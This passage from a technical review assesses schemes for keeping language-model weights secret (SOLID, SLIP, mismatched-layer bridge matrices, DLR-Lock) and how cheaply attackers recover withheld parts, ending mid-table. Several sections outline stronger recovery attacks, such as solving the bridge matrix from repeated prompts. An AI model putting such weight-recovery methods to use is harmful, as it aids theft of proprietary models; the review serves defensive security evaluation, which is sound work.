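In the first two attacks, Huang and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.00002 and lowered it toward zero during training. That rate is normal for fine-tuning a model that already works, but it is roughly a tenth of what developers use when they train from random weights. Their optimizer, AdamW, moves each weight by at most about the learning rate in one step. With 128 examples per step, five passes over the basic set take about 2,000 steps, so no weight in Llama 2 7B could move by much more than 0.02 in total. The random starting values are typically around 0.01 in size. A weight could move the full 0.02 only if nearly every step went in the same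 direction, and steps usually partly cancel, so the replacement layer probably stayed close to its random starting values.

Huang and colleagues note that the training loss of the 70-billion-parameter model had leveled off after three passes. The loss levels off with this schedule in any case, because the learning rate approaches zero.

Other runs count against this explanation. The attack with 500,000 examples also failed, although it had about ten times as many steps if it used the same number of passes. The third attack used a learning rate more than seven times as high, smaller batches and thirty passes, so its weights could change substantially. Its training targets also held much more information. Each token supplies 8,192 target numbers for Llama 2 70B, so even with short examples there were about 50 for each missing weight. Many of those numbers are redundant, but a shortage of data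 isn't an obvious reason for the attack to score about the same as guessing.

The third attack may have failed because of its loss, the squared difference between the replacement's vectors and the true ones. Models in the Llama family are known to produce a few values far larger than the rest, so a replacement could lower the total error by matching those few while missing most of what later layers need. The paper doesn't report the remaining error, so this is a guess. Whatever the cause, when a replacement fails despite plenty of targets, long training and a suitable learning rate, a poor training method is at least as likely an explanation as a real barrier.

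All of the results in this part come from one team. The code is public, so another group could repeat the attack on the first layer with a higher learning rate, a better starting point for the replacement layer and a few billion tokens of ordinary text. That would be more useful than further benchmarks at the same budget.

### How well the difficulty score predicted the results

Huang and colleagues compared the distillation difficulty score, which is the attacker's loss before any training, with the recovery they measured as they varied the position and amount of hidden weights. Recovery fell closely as the score rose, with correlations of −0.98 for Llama 2 7B, −0.95 for Phi-2, −0.94 for Phi-1.5 and −0.92 for Mistral 7B (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Correlations between the rankings were weaker, from −0.80 to −0.87. Many of the hidden sets ended at the floor, where the order of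 results is random.

The score can't be compared across models. Hiding layer 10 of Llama 2 7B gives a score of 10.33, and the attacker recovered nothing. Hiding layer 26 of Mistral 7B gives 10.34, and the attacker recovered about half of the original model's average performance. A vendor could use the score to rank layers within a model, but not to decide that a given value is safe.

The derivation of the score assumes that the replacement weights stay near their starting values. If they did so in the main attack, this would also help explain the high correlations, because the attack's result would be close to what one would expect from the starting loss. A stronger attack could remove these correlations.

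The relationship did not hold in OPT-350M, a Meta model with 350 million parameters and 24 layers. The correlation was only −0.33, and the rank correlation was −0.24. The two layers just above the first pair had the highest difficulty score of any pair, 9.32, but were the easiest to replace, with a result of 91.5%. Hiding layers somewhat below the middle protected the model best, and even then the attacker reached 81.1%.

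Those percentages need adjusting because OPT-350M is so weak that guessing alone gets 61% of its scores. Even when intact, it does worse than guessing on one of the science tests. If guessing counts as zero, the attacker recovered between half and four fifths of the lost performance, depending on which pair of layers was hidden, and about 70% when it was the first pair.

Huang and colleagues present this as a limit of their score in small models, but it is also a case where an attacker with a small dataset replaced the bottom layers fairly well. The model's small size may be the reason, but OPT-350M also rescales each token's vector after every block, whereas the larger models rescale it before. Rescaling afterwards would stop a random layer from passing on vectors of the wrong size, and might make the layer easier to train. If so, the failure in the larger models would be partly due to the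 random starting weights, which an attacker could change.

### Hiding the strongest part of each matrix

Whole layers aren't the only thing a vendor can withhold. Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024), in *SLIP*, propose a scheme, developed mostly at Microsoft, that splits individual weight matrices between a trusted server and the customer's device. It relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest:

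$$W = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \sigma_j\, u_j v_j^{\top}$$

Each piece of the matrix is one column vector $u_j$ times one row vector $v_j$, scaled by a strength $\sigma_j$. The server keeps the $k$ strongest pieces, and the device gets the sum of the others. In trained language models the strengths fall off quickly, so a few pieces account for much of the matrix. In a simulation of a simplified model based on Llama 2, the server kept 50 pieces from each of 70 matrices and did 1.5% of the computation.

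The device and the server then have to work together on every token. The server adds random numbers to each vector before sending it and subtracts their effect from the device's reply. Refael and colleagues prove that the masked vectors carry no information about the true ones, so the attacker doesn't get the boundary activations at the split matrices. This rules out the third attack on SOLID, which trained against those activations.

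The proof leaves open whether an attacker can rebuild the model from the device's part. For that Refael and colleagues define a safe decomposition. Suppose an attacker who has the exposed part and can query the complete model is able to build an approximation of it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of parameters. The decomposition is safe if another attacker, with queries alone, can also build an approximately equally good copy in polynomial time. In other words, the exposed weights are no help beyond what the queries already give. They measure the quality of a copy by its average loss, which they call risk. (Their formula requires the copy's risk to be at most $1-\epsilon$ times the original's, which would make it better than the original, so they presumably meant $1+\epsilon$.)

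Their security theorem assumes that the decomposition is safe. They hypothesize that all language models have a safe decomposition, and they support this hypothesis with experiments.

The definition is the right idea, but it uses the wrong measure of compute, because polynomial time doesn't distinguish a \$100 attack from a \$100 million one. Distilling a model from scratch also takes polynomial time, since the time grows in proportion to the model's size and the number of tokens. If distillation can produce a good copy, then every decomposition is safe by this definition, including one that hides nothing. In a footnote, Refael and colleagues mention a more practical alternative, which counts an attack as efficient if it uses far fewer operations than retraining by brute force. With that change, the definition would measure almost the same thing as the relative recovery cost.

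They also define the usefulness of a decomposition against an attack $A$, which compares losses directly:

$$\kappa_A = \frac{\text{risk}(\text{original})}{\text{risk}(\text{model rebuilt by } A)}$$

A value near 1 means the attacker has recovered the model. The paper uses its own symbol for $f$, the withheld share of the parameters. Neither measure includes the compute or data the attacker used.

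### What the SLIP tests measured

Most of the experiments measure how badly the exposed part of the model works before anyone tries to repair it. Refael and colleagues removed fewer than ten of the strongest pieces from a single matrix in a single layer of Llama 2 7B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small. For some types of matrix, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from around 10 to thousands. These figures are averages over a model's layers, and perplexity is so sensitive to large errors that one layer can dominate the average. If perplexity were 10 for 31 layers and 100,000 for one, the average would be above 3,000.

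They also skipped groups of one to seven consecutive layers, passing the vectors straight to the layer above the gap. Skipping the earliest layers did the most damage, followed by the last ones, so they recommend protecting both. An attacker who lacks a middle layer can therefore start from a model that skips it, which still works to some extent. In the Llama 2 7B position experiments, Huang and colleagues instead started from random weights, which gave a loss above 10 for every layer up to 16. Their floor-level results for layers between the bottom few and the middle are probably due in good part to that starting point.

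Only one SLIP experiment tested recovery. Refael and colleagues split Phi-2 in five ways, varying the number of pieces and the number of layers covered, and added a sixth version with random weights. All six started at the level of a random model. The researchers then fine-tuned each one for ten passes on Alpaca with LoRA, a method that keeps the existing weights fixed and learns a small correction to each matrix. They report that the versions that put 92% to 97.5% of the model on the device resisted recovery, so withholding 2.5% to 8% was enough against this attack. The recovered perplexities appear only in a chart. Their description of the trend is contradictory, with recovery getting easier both when the vendor puts less of the model on the device and when it exposes more. Elsewhere they write that putting less on the device makes recovery harder, which is surely what they meant.

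Like the attacks on SOLID, this one used very little data. Alpaca has about 52,000 examples of roughly 100 tokens each, or about 5 million tokens, while Microsoft trained Phi-2 on 1.4 trillion. The attack also did not use the complete model's answers, although the definition of a safe decomposition allows the attacker to query that model.

The choice of LoRA also matters because a LoRA correction and the part that SLIP withholds are both matrices made of a limited number of simple pieces. A correction with fewer pieces than the vendor removed can't fill the gap exactly, however long the training lasts, but one with as many could in principle. Refael and colleagues don't state how many pieces their corrections had.

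Refael and colleagues show that withholding only one piece of a matrix is useless. Because the pieces are perpendicular to each other, the directions of the others determine the direction of the missing one, and only its strength remains unknown. The researchers advise withholding at least two pieces, and in practice about 50.

The paper's reasoning can be extended. In a square matrix, the exposed pieces also determine the space in which the missing ones lie, so $k^2$ numbers are enough to describe how $k$ missing pieces are arranged inside it. An attention matrix in Llama 2 7B is 4,096 × 4,096, and its 50 strongest pieces contain about 407,000 independent numbers. If those pieces are missing, the exposed part leaves only 2,500 of these numbers undetermined, as long as the device's copy is precise enough to distinguish the missing directions from weak ones. The MLP matrices aren't square,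 so about 350,000 of the 750,000 numbers in their 50 strongest pieces remain undetermined.

The withheld fraction overstates how many unknowns an attacker on SLIP has to recover, by a factor of more than 100 for the attention matrices. Recovering them could still take a lot of compute, because the attacker has to find them through a model with many nonlinear steps. An attack that trains only those unknowns would be much better suited to SLIP than general-purpose fine-tuning on Alpaca, but the published test doesn't include one.

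## Experiments that measure recovery against training from scratch

The attacks on SOLID used at most 256 million tokens, so their failures don't show how much a better-funded attacker would have to spend. Two other studies trained damaged models on billions of tokens and compared the compute with that of a fresh training run. Long and colleagues, at the company Pluralis Research, presented their test of mismatched layers at NeurIPS 2025. Sakamoto and colleagues, at Apple, measured the compute needed to undo their own scheme for making published weights hard to fine-tune. Both experiments are small, but they come closest to measuring the relative recovery cost directly.

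### How the layers stop fitting together

In the network that Long and colleagues describe, the machines on either side of a boundary regularly build a new random matrix $T$ and its inverse into their weights, which leaves the model's output unchanged, and then delete the matrix. The changes accumulate, so a layer from time $t$ and the layer above it from a later time $t'$ differ by the product of all the matrices in between:

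$$\hat{T} = T(t+1)\,T(t+2)\cdots T(t')$$

Long and colleagues call this product the bridge matrix. Attackers see only the matrices their own machines handled, which is enough to bridge one interval but not several. Newcomers must also wait two intervals before they get a stage, so nobody can leave and rejoin quickly enough to exploit the ability to bridge one.

Skip connections strengthen the scheme. They carry a vector around a layer's blocks, and the result must be in the same coordinates as the blocks' output. The scheme therefore adds a matrix $Q$ to the skip path and updates it to $T_{\text{in}}^{-1}\,Q\,T_{\text{out}}$, which depends on the boundaries below and above the layer. This ties every layer to both of its neighbors, so an attacker needs all the layers from within three consecutive intervals.

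An attacker with a share $p$ of the machines, in a network with $R$ copies of each of $S$ stages, has a chance of roughly $(n-2)(3pR)^S$ of collecting such a set within $n$ intervals. With 1% of the machines, ten copies of each of 20 stages, and a new matrix every 30 seconds, the exact formula gives about 2 in a million over a year. Without the matrices, the same attacker would almost certainly have every stage within an hour. The estimate assumes that the network reassigns machines at random in every interval. Under the same assumption, a coalition with 10% of the machines would have a 42% chance of a matching set in any three intervals, so the scheme works only if no coalition gets that large.

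The protection adds little overhead. For Llama 3.2 1B, Long and colleagues estimate 3% more latency, 0.1% more network traffic and 10% more graphics memory. After 10,000 changes at 32-bit precision, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text had moved by less than 0.01. These results come from simulations on single machines, not a real network.

### Fine-tuning the mismatched layers

An attacker who stays in the network long enough will probably collect every layer, but from different times. Long and colleagues simulated this with Llama 3.2 1B by treating each layer as a separate stage, applying the random matrices, and joining layers that no longer matched. The joined model started out about as bad as one with random weights. They fine-tuned it on FineWeb until its perplexity reached 20, and compared this with training the same architecture on FineWeb from random weights to the same perplexity.

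The fine-tuning took at least 60% of the compute of the run from scratch, and at least 60% of the tokens, because both runs use the same compute per token. Long and colleagues got this result both with the weights Meta released and with weights they trained themselves on FineWeb.

The attacker was missing very little of the model. Most of the tests used orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. An orthogonal matrix of width 2,048 has $2048 \times 2047 / 2$, or about 2.1 million, free numbers. If all 15 boundaries between layers were mismatched, the attacker lacked about 31 million numbers, or 2.5% of the model's 1.24 billion parameters. Unrestricted invertible matrices would double that. The withheld fraction $f$ was 0 because the attacker had every parameter in scrambled form. If recovery had scaled in proportion to the missing numbers, it would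 have taken 2.5% of the training run, not 60%.

The most likely explanation is that this attack adjusts all the weights at once, starting from a model that doesn't work at all, rather than looking for the missing numbers. Long and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.00002, the usual value for fine-tuning Llama, to 0.0003, the usual value for training it from scratch. The best rate was near the bottom of that range with a few mismatched boundaries and near the top with many. A high learning rate changes the weights a lot and probably overwrites much of what they contained.

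An attack that kept the layers fixed and trained only a connecting matrix at each boundary would have to learn 63 million parameters instead of 1.24 billion. Long and colleagues don't report trying this. It might fail, because the error signal would still have to pass through a stack of mismatched layers, but the published test doesn't show whether it would.

They also tested matrices that stretch vectors slightly as well as rotating them, with a parameter $\varepsilon$ that sets the amount of stretching. They expected a distortion that varies more sharply to take longer to unlearn, because neural networks learn smooth functions before sharply varying ones. More stretching made recovery slightly harder for the attacker, but it also damaged the model's own training. In GPT-2 Small, the final loss was 3.28 without any matrices, 3.27 with orthogonal ones and 3.66 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so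 stretching can add little protection without degrading the model.

### How good a model with perplexity 20 is

Perplexity on FineWeb misses most of what Llama 3.2 1B gained from its other training data, so an attacker could reach the target of 20 without recovering it. Meta's released model has a perplexity of roughly 19 on FineWeb after training on up to 9 trillion tokens. Training from random weights on 20 billion FineWeb tokens brought the same design to a better perplexity of 17. Meta trained on a broad mixture that included code and several languages, while the comparison model had the advantage of training only on FineWeb.

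Long and colleagues continued the runs to a perplexity of 17. The table compares the results for orthogonal matrices at perplexities of 20 and 17. The paper gives the number of tokens needed to train from scratch only for 17. For 20, the scaling-law formula gives 7 to 8 billion tokens, calculated from the figure for 17.

| Target perplexity | Tokens from scratch | Tokens from mismatched layers | Tokens saved |
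|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 7.5 billion (estimate) | at least 60%, or 4.5 billion | at most 3 billion |
| 17 | 20 billion | at least 80%, or 16 billion | at most 4 billion |

The saving is about the same at both targets, as one would expect if mismatched layers gave the attacker a fixed head start worth a few billion tokens. The ratio would then get closer to 1 as the original training run got longer, and the 60% would understate the protection of a fully trained model. This inference is tentative because a perplexity of 17 is better than Meta's model ever achieved. With Meta's weights, the longer run therefore measures how fast the model learns FineWeb as well as how fast it recovers. This problem may not affect the weights that Long and colleagues trained themselves.

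The sums are also tiny. At the prices used earlier, training from scratch to a perplexity of 20 would cost about \$80, and recovering to that level about \$50. Long and colleagues conclude that even medium-sized coalitions couldn't afford such an attack. This may well be true of a model that cost \$100 million, if recovery still costs about 60% as much as training from scratch, but they tested recovery at only one size. The missing numbers would make up a similar share of a large model. In Llama 2 70B, orthogonal matrices at all 79 boundaries would have 2.7 billion free numbers, or 3.8% of the parameters. Whether recovery would also cost a similar share of training is unknown.

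The attacker in this test also had no teacher model to learn from. Participants in a network that serves a finished model can presumably send it prompts like any other customer, and they see the activations that pass through their own machines. Training on the model's responses or on those activations would give the attacker more information per token than training on FineWeb.

Long and colleagues write that the ratio "does not fall below 0.6" even for an attacker with every layer. But they measured only one kind of attack, with standard settings and a search over the learning rate, so 0.6 is an upper bound for this target on this model, not a lower bound. A ratio of 0.6 would meet the threshold of 0.1 that they propose, but not the one that Long set in 2024, which allowed no saving over training from scratch.

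### What happens when the same input passes through twice

Long and colleagues themselves describe a condition under which the protection disappears. If the same text passes through the network at times $t$ and $t'$, the activations at a boundary differ only by the bridge matrix:

$$X(t') = X(t)\,\hat{T}$$

An attacker who has both sets of activations can solve this for $\hat{T}$ with ordinary linear algebra. The solution is exact if at least 2,048 of the vectors are linearly independent, and a single batch of four 1,024-token texts contains 4,096 vectors. With fewer independent vectors, an approximate solution may still be possible. The attacker would then pay only for taking part in the network.

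They consider this impractical. During training, the network sends randomly chosen data through randomly chosen copies of the model, so the same batch is very unlikely to reach the attacker twice. The weights also change between the two times. An attacker who controls an earlier stage could send fabricated activations through both times, but the network can compare each machine's activations with its earlier ones and with those from other copies of the same stage, and expel machines whose activations look wrong.

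The defense is convincing for training and less so for a finished model, because a finished model's weights are fixed and customers choose its inputs. Many requests to a commercial model begin with the same standing instructions, and in a language model the activations for an opening passage don't depend on what follows. Repeated inputs would therefore be normal, and a check for unusual activations wouldn't flag them. Long and colleagues tested neither the attack nor the defense, so the 60% applies only where no input repeats.

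### Relearning every MLP block

DLR-Lock, the scheme of Sakamoto and colleagues, replaces each MLP block with a long chain of very thin layers that computes nearly the same function with about as many parameters. In Qwen3-0.6B, each chain has 141 layers. Running the locked model takes no more arithmetic than running the original, but fine-tuning is much more demanding because the backward pass needs the vectors from every layer in every chain. On Wikipedia text, the locked model needed at least 6.4 times as many operations as the original to reach the same loss, and it never reached the original's lowest loss.

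An attacker can avoid this by turning the chains back into ordinary MLP blocks, which Sakamoto and colleagues call reverse distillation. The attacker copies the attention blocks and the embedding from the locked model and initializes new MLP blocks randomly. The 28 MLP blocks of Qwen3-0.6B contain 264 million of its 596 million parameters, so $f$ is 44%. They contain 60% of the parameters if the embedding is excluded. The chains contain no scrambled copy of the original MLP weights, so those weights are missing rather than transformed. But the attacker can feed any vector into a chain and read the output, which is better access than almost any other attacker has.

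The recovery has two phases. In the regression phase, each new MLP block trains separately to reproduce the output of the chain it replaces. In the distillation phase, the assembled model trains to match the locked model's probabilities for the 1,000 most likely next tokens. Sakamoto and colleagues tried 19 combinations of phase lengths, with up to 500,000 regression steps and up to 300,000 distillation steps. They measured perplexity on a fixed sample of 819,000 tokens.

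Counting perplexity differences below 0.1 as ties, the cheapest combination to reach the best perplexity used 50,000 regression steps and 300,000 distillation steps. The table compares it with the other relevant runs. The dollar figures again assume an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed and costing \$2 an hour.

| Run | Tokens | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locking the model | 2.9 billion | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ | \$9 |
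| Cheapest recovery | 2.7 billion | 7.5 × 10¹⁸ | \$10 |
| Training from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter | 12 billion | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | \$60 |
| Alibaba's pretraining of Qwen3-0.6B | up to 36 trillion | up to 1.3 × 10²³ | about \$0.2 million |

Undoing the lock therefore takes slightly more compute than applying it, and about 50 times as much as the fine-tuning run that Sakamoto and colleagues used for comparison. An attacker with one task in mind would do better to fine-tune the locked model directly. Someone who plans many adaptations, or wants to share the unlocked model, needs to run the recovery only once.

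The operation counts leave out the locked model's computation because an attacker can store its outputs and reuse them. Computing those outputs once adds about 40% to the cheapest recovery and brings its cost to about \$15.

Sakamoto and colleagues describe their result, about a fifth of the compute of a compute-optimal training run, as a lower bound. Perplexity was still falling at the largest budget they tried, so the figure is a lower bound on the compute needed for full recovery with their method. They also cite the fact that the run used the least compute in their set, but this counts against a lower bound, because a method outside the set could use even less. A vendor can't determine from this figure, or from the 60% reported by Long and colleagues, how much compute the best attack would need.

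They give one theoretical reason why recovery might stay incomplete. After the first stage of locking, each chain closely imitates an MLP block, so an ordinary MLP block can imitate the chain. The second stage trains all the chains together, and they drift away from the original blocks while compensating for one another's errors. A drifted chain may compute something that no ordinary MLP block of the same size can match. If so, the attacker can't tell from the regression loss how close the attack is to recovering the original model or when to stop. Their runs are consistent with this idea but don't prove it. For every combination with 500,000 regression steps, another with less regression and more distillation did as well using less compute.

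### A fifth of which training run

A run of 20 tokens per parameter is a strange standard for Qwen3-0.6B, which may have trained on 3,000 times as many tokens. The recovery that used the least compute took about 0.006% of the compute of Alibaba's run. The denominator should be the compute needed to train from scratch to the level that the rebuilt model reached, so neither run is the right comparison.

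Sakamoto and colleagues also trained a model of this size from scratch on 140 billion tokens of Nemotron-CC, a filtered collection of web text. It had a lower perplexity on that collection than Qwen3-0.6B (13.5 against 14.9), although the two models split text into tokens differently. But on MMLU it scored 24.8%, about what guessing gives, while Qwen3-0.6B scored 40.3%. So perplexity on web text fails as a measure of recovery here, as it does for Llama on FineWeb.

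The locking run gives a better estimate, because it is also a recovery experiment. To lock Qwen3-0.6B, Sakamoto and colleagues kept its attention blocks and embedding, replaced every MLP block with random chains, and trained the chains with the original model as teacher. An attacker who lacked the MLP blocks but could see their inputs and outputs would do much the same. Sakamoto and colleagues, like that attacker, didn't have Alibaba's training data. They repeated the procedure on two larger Qwen3 models.

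| Model | Share of parameters replaced | Nemotron-CC perplexity, original and rebuilt | MMLU, original and rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44% | 14.9, 14.9 | 40.3%, 36.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 61% | 11.95, 11.94 | 55.4%, 48.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 8.57, 9.06 | 73.0%, 58.1% |

If guessing counts as zero, the two smaller rebuilt models kept about 77% of the original's MMLU score, even though they matched its perplexity almost exactly. The largest kept 69%. All three were distilled on the same 0.82 billion tokens, and Sakamoto and colleagues think the largest model fell short partly because it didn't get more tokens to match its size. A longer distillation of the smallest model supports this, since tripling the steps lowered its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 23.5 to 21.5, the same as the original's.

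For the smallest model, rebuilding took 6.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 9.7 × 10¹⁸ with the teacher's computation included. The model trained from scratch used 5 × 10²⁰ operations and still scored at chance on MMLU. Judged by MMLU, recovery with 44% of the parameters missing therefore took less than 2% of the operations needed to train from scratch. This bound is approximate, because a better training recipe or more question-like data might have lifted the model trained from scratch above chance sooner, but only a very large improvement would bring the ratio near the 60% of Long and colleagues.

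The third failed attack on SOLID trained the missing layers in isolation, on their inputs and outputs, and scored no better than guessing. By contrast, Sakamoto and colleagues replaced all 28 MLP blocks of Qwen3-0.6B, including the bottom ones, and got a poor but clearly working model with regression alone, before any distillation. It had a perplexity of 21.8 on Nemotron-CC and scored 31.1% on MMLU.

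This work used about 2 billion training tokens, while the SOLID attack set had at most 26 million. It also used a different learning rate, 0.001, and divided each token's error by the size of the correct output, which stops a few very large values from dominating the loss. The attention blocks stayed in place, whereas the SOLID attacker had to replace those too. The comparison makes a poor training method a more plausible reason for the SOLID result, but it doesn't settle whether a whole missing bottom layer is recoverable.

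### The attacker's training text

Commercial developers normally keep their training data private, and Sakamoto and colleagues measured how much this hinders an attacker. They repeated the recovery of the locked Qwen3-0.6B with three collections of text, using distillation alone and 10 billion tokens each time. One collection was Nemotron-CC, which they had used to lock the model. The others were the cleaned and raw versions of C4, an older public collection of web pages.

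| Text used by the attacker | Perplexity after 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC | 15.20 |
| C4, cleaned | 15.70 |
| C4, raw | 16.05 |

The locked model's perplexity on Nemotron-CC is 14.9. The attacker with the matching text came within 2% of that, and the attacker with raw web pages came within 8%. The order was the same at every budget, and all three were still improving when the runs ended. By the scaling-law conversion, even a model only 0.02 nats worse (about 2% in perplexity) than one trained on 36 trillion tokens performs like one trained on just 18% to 39% as many tokens, if the formula holds that far beyond the runs that produced it.

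Part of the difference may come from the test. If the scoring sample also came from Nemotron-CC, as their other perplexity figures suggest, then training on that collection would help, just as training on FineWeb helped the model of Long and colleagues. Scores on unrelated text would show how much of the difference remains without this overlap. Nemotron-CC is public, so someone attacking this model could download it. Only a provider who locked a model with private text would have the advantage that Sakamoto and colleagues describe.

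Their own locking runs give some independent evidence that the text matters. When they used Nemotron-CC to lock the model they had trained on it, the model's score on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, fell by 1.6 points. When they used it to lock Qwen3-0.6B, the score fell by 5.2 points. The obvious explanation, and the one they favor, is a mismatch between Nemotron-CC and Alibaba's training data. But perplexity on Nemotron-CC showed the opposite pattern, rising from 13.5 to 14.2 in the matched run and staying level in the mismatched one. The two runs also used different learning rates.

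Using the wrong text made recovery less efficient but did not prevent it. An attacker with 10 billion tokens of raw web pages and the locked model's output probabilities still brought a model missing 44% of its parameters to within 8% of the original perplexity, for about \$40 of compute.

### Comparing the two designs

The headline figures of 60% and about a fifth answer different questions, as the table shows.

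| | Long and colleagues | Sakamoto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
| What the attacker holds | every layer, from different times | the attention blocks and the embedding |
| What is missing | up to 31 million alignment numbers, 2.5% of the parameter count | 264 million weights, 44% of the parameters |
| Teacher | none | the outputs of every missing block and of the whole model |
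| Target | perplexity 20 on FineWeb | the best perplexity among the runs tried |
| Cost of comparison | a run from scratch to the same perplexity | a run of 20 tokens per parameter, whatever its perplexity |
| Tokens the attacker used | about 4.5 billion (estimate) | 2.7 billion |

Long and colleagues used the better baseline because they compared two runs that ended at the same perplexity. Sakamoto and colleagues tested the more realistic attacker, who uses whatever the published model reveals.

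The attacker who lacked 44% of the parameters needed fewer tokens than the one who lacked 2.5%. The teacher probably accounts for most of this difference. It provides separate targets for each missing block, so each block can be trained before the rest of the model works. Without a teacher, the only training signal comes from predicting the next token, and that signal has to pass through layers that don't yet work together.

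The simplest estimate from scaling laws is 20 tokens per missing parameter. For the MLP blocks, this gives 5.3 billion tokens, which is about right, since the recoveries used between 2.7 billion and 10 billion and came close to the locked model's perplexity. For the mismatched boundaries, it gives 0.6 billion tokens, but the attack needed at least seven times as many.

Neither team reported how the training needed for recovery changes with the amount missing, which a vendor would need to know to choose how much to hide. Sakamoto and colleagues expect that restoring only some of the MLP blocks would take less training than the full recovery, and that the remaining chains would need as much training as before, but they didn't test this. Long and colleagues evidently trained models with only a few mismatched boundaries, since they report the best learning rate for that case, but they published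 the amount of training needed only for models with many.

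## Indirect evidence from vision networks and from pruned and enlarged language models

Long and colleagues and Sakamoto and colleagues each published the compute needed for essentially one gap in the weights. Several other groups have varied how much of a trained network they keep and measured the training needed to reach good performance. One group kept the lower layers of image classifiers, while others shrank a language model or enlarged a small one. None of them tried to restore the missing part of a stolen language model, and each difference from that case raises or lowers the estimate of the training required.

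### Keeping the lower layers of an image classifier

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who infer a network's weights from the power consumption of the device that runs it. The attacker records the power draw while the device processes many known images, then uses these recordings, called traces, to test guesses for one weight at a time. The attack must start with the first layer, because testing a guess in one layer requires the outputs of all the layers below it.

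The number of traces needed grows roughly exponentially with depth. In VGG-11, an image network with 11 layers, 500 traces were enough to approximate the second layer, 1,000 the third, 2,000 the fourth and 5,000 the fifth. In ResNet-18, which has 21 layers, even 200,000 traces were not enough to recover the whole network. An attacker with a limited budget therefore recovers only the lower layers.

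Qaiss and colleagues kept the recovered layers, filled the others with random weights and fine-tuned the network on labeled images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They measured how many images the network needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy, up to the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set. They did this for VGG-11, ResNet-18 and a simpler network with eight layers. All three needed substantially fewer images when they kept more of the original layers. The amounts appear only in a chart.

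The number of layers an attacker holds is a poor guide to how much of these networks they have. The table gives the shares for the eight-layer network, calculated from its published dimensions.

| Lower layers held | Share of parameters held | Withheld fraction $f$ | Share of the arithmetic per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 1.8% | 98% | 27% |
| 4 of 8 | 12% | 88% | 63% |
| 6 of 8 | 52% | 48% | 99% |
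| 7 of 8 | 99.8% | 0.2% | almost all |

An attacker who has the lower half of the image network's layers still lacks 88% of its parameters. If those layers greatly reduce the number of training images needed, that saving comes from only 12% of the parameters. This is possible because the lower layers of an image network detect simple patterns such as edges, which nearly every later step uses. A language model's lower layers may be less useful for their size. They also hold a larger share of its parameters, because its layers are all about the same size.

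Most of the other differences from stealing a language model make recovery look cheaper than it would be:

- The missing layers are always at the top, which was also the easy case in the SOLID experiments.
- The network only has to choose among ten classes, so its upper layers don't store the large body of facts that a language model has to relearn.
- The attacker trains on the public collection that the original was built for. A thief of a commercial model would rarely have its training data.
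- The tolerance is loose. VGG-11 classifies 92.8% of the test images correctly, so a copy that is 1.1 points worse makes 15% more mistakes.

One difference works in the opposite direction, since the attacker learned only from the labels, while someone who holds the device could also feed it images and train on its outputs.

The experiment measured the saving in images, but a network can train on the same images many times, so a 90% saving in images could be a much smaller saving in compute. The recovery cost also includes obtaining the held weights, which is most of the cost here. Analyzing 200,000 traces of ResNet-18 took about 2,400 GPU-hours, which Qaiss and colleagues price at more than \$5,000. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from scratch costs a few dollars at most.

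They also simulated the traces without measurement noise. When they added noise at the level they estimate for real recordings, they recovered the exact values of only about a third of the first-layer weights and under 2% of the second-layer weights from 12 million traces of a different trained network.

Qaiss and colleagues took the rebuilt networks that had come within 1.1 points of the original and used each to design slightly altered images that it misclassified. The more original layers a rebuilt network contained, the more often the original also misclassified its images. With few original layers, the success rate fell toward that of images designed with an independently trained network. Partial weights may therefore help an attacker find a model's weaknesses more than accuracy scores suggest.

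### Layers that depend on their neighbors

An attacker can save compute by keeping the weights they hold fixed, but an experiment by Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) suggests that this can prevent full recovery. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, they trained an eight-layer network on half the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They then froze the first few layers, reset the layers above to random weights, and retrained those layers on the same roughly 645,000 images.

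With one or two layers frozen, the retrained network did as well as the original, which classified 62.5% of the test images correctly. Accuracy fell with three to six layers frozen, most at four and five, and was nearly back to the original level with seven. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that neighboring layers in the middle of the network had adapted to each other during the original training in a way that the upper layers could not relearn alone. When they also trained the previously frozen layers, the drop disappeared.

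This fits the SOLID result that freezing the held weights did no harm when only the top layer was missing, since the top was also easy to relearn here. It suggests that an attacker who lacks the upper half of a model should train all the weights, which loses the compute that freezing saves on each token. The effect may be weaker in language models because they have skip connections, which probably make each layer less dependent on the one just below it. The network Yosinski and colleagues used had none.

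The experiment shows the accuracy that long retraining reaches, but little about how much compute retraining needs, because every retraining run lasted 450,000 steps, as long as the original run. Trained weights still helped after that many steps. When Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from a network trained on the other half of the classes and let all the layers train, the resulting network was on average 1.6 points more accurate than one trained only on the target classes. A fragment can thus be useful even to an attacker whose data differ from the victim's.

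### Retraining language models after pruning

Pruning removes parts of a trained model to make it smaller and reduce the compute needed to run it. The smaller model usually works badly at first, so the developer trains it further. Pruning therefore tests how quickly a damaged language model recovers, with far larger models and far more tokens than the experiments on theft used.

In *Sheared LLaMA*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023) cut Llama 2 7B to 2.7 billion and 1.3 billion parameters. They attached a gate to every layer, attention head, MLP unit and vector dimension, and trained the gates along with the weights on 0.4 billion tokens to learn which parts to remove. They then trained the smaller models on 50 billion tokens of RedPajama, a public imitation of the first Llama models' training data.

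Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, pruned NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 15B. They ranked its parts by how strongly each responded to 1,024 samples of text, removed those that responded least, and trained the remaining model to match the original's output distribution. This produced Minitron 8B, which they then pruned to make Minitron 4B.

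| Pruned model | Share of parameters removed | Retraining tokens | Model trained from scratch for comparison | Tokens relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
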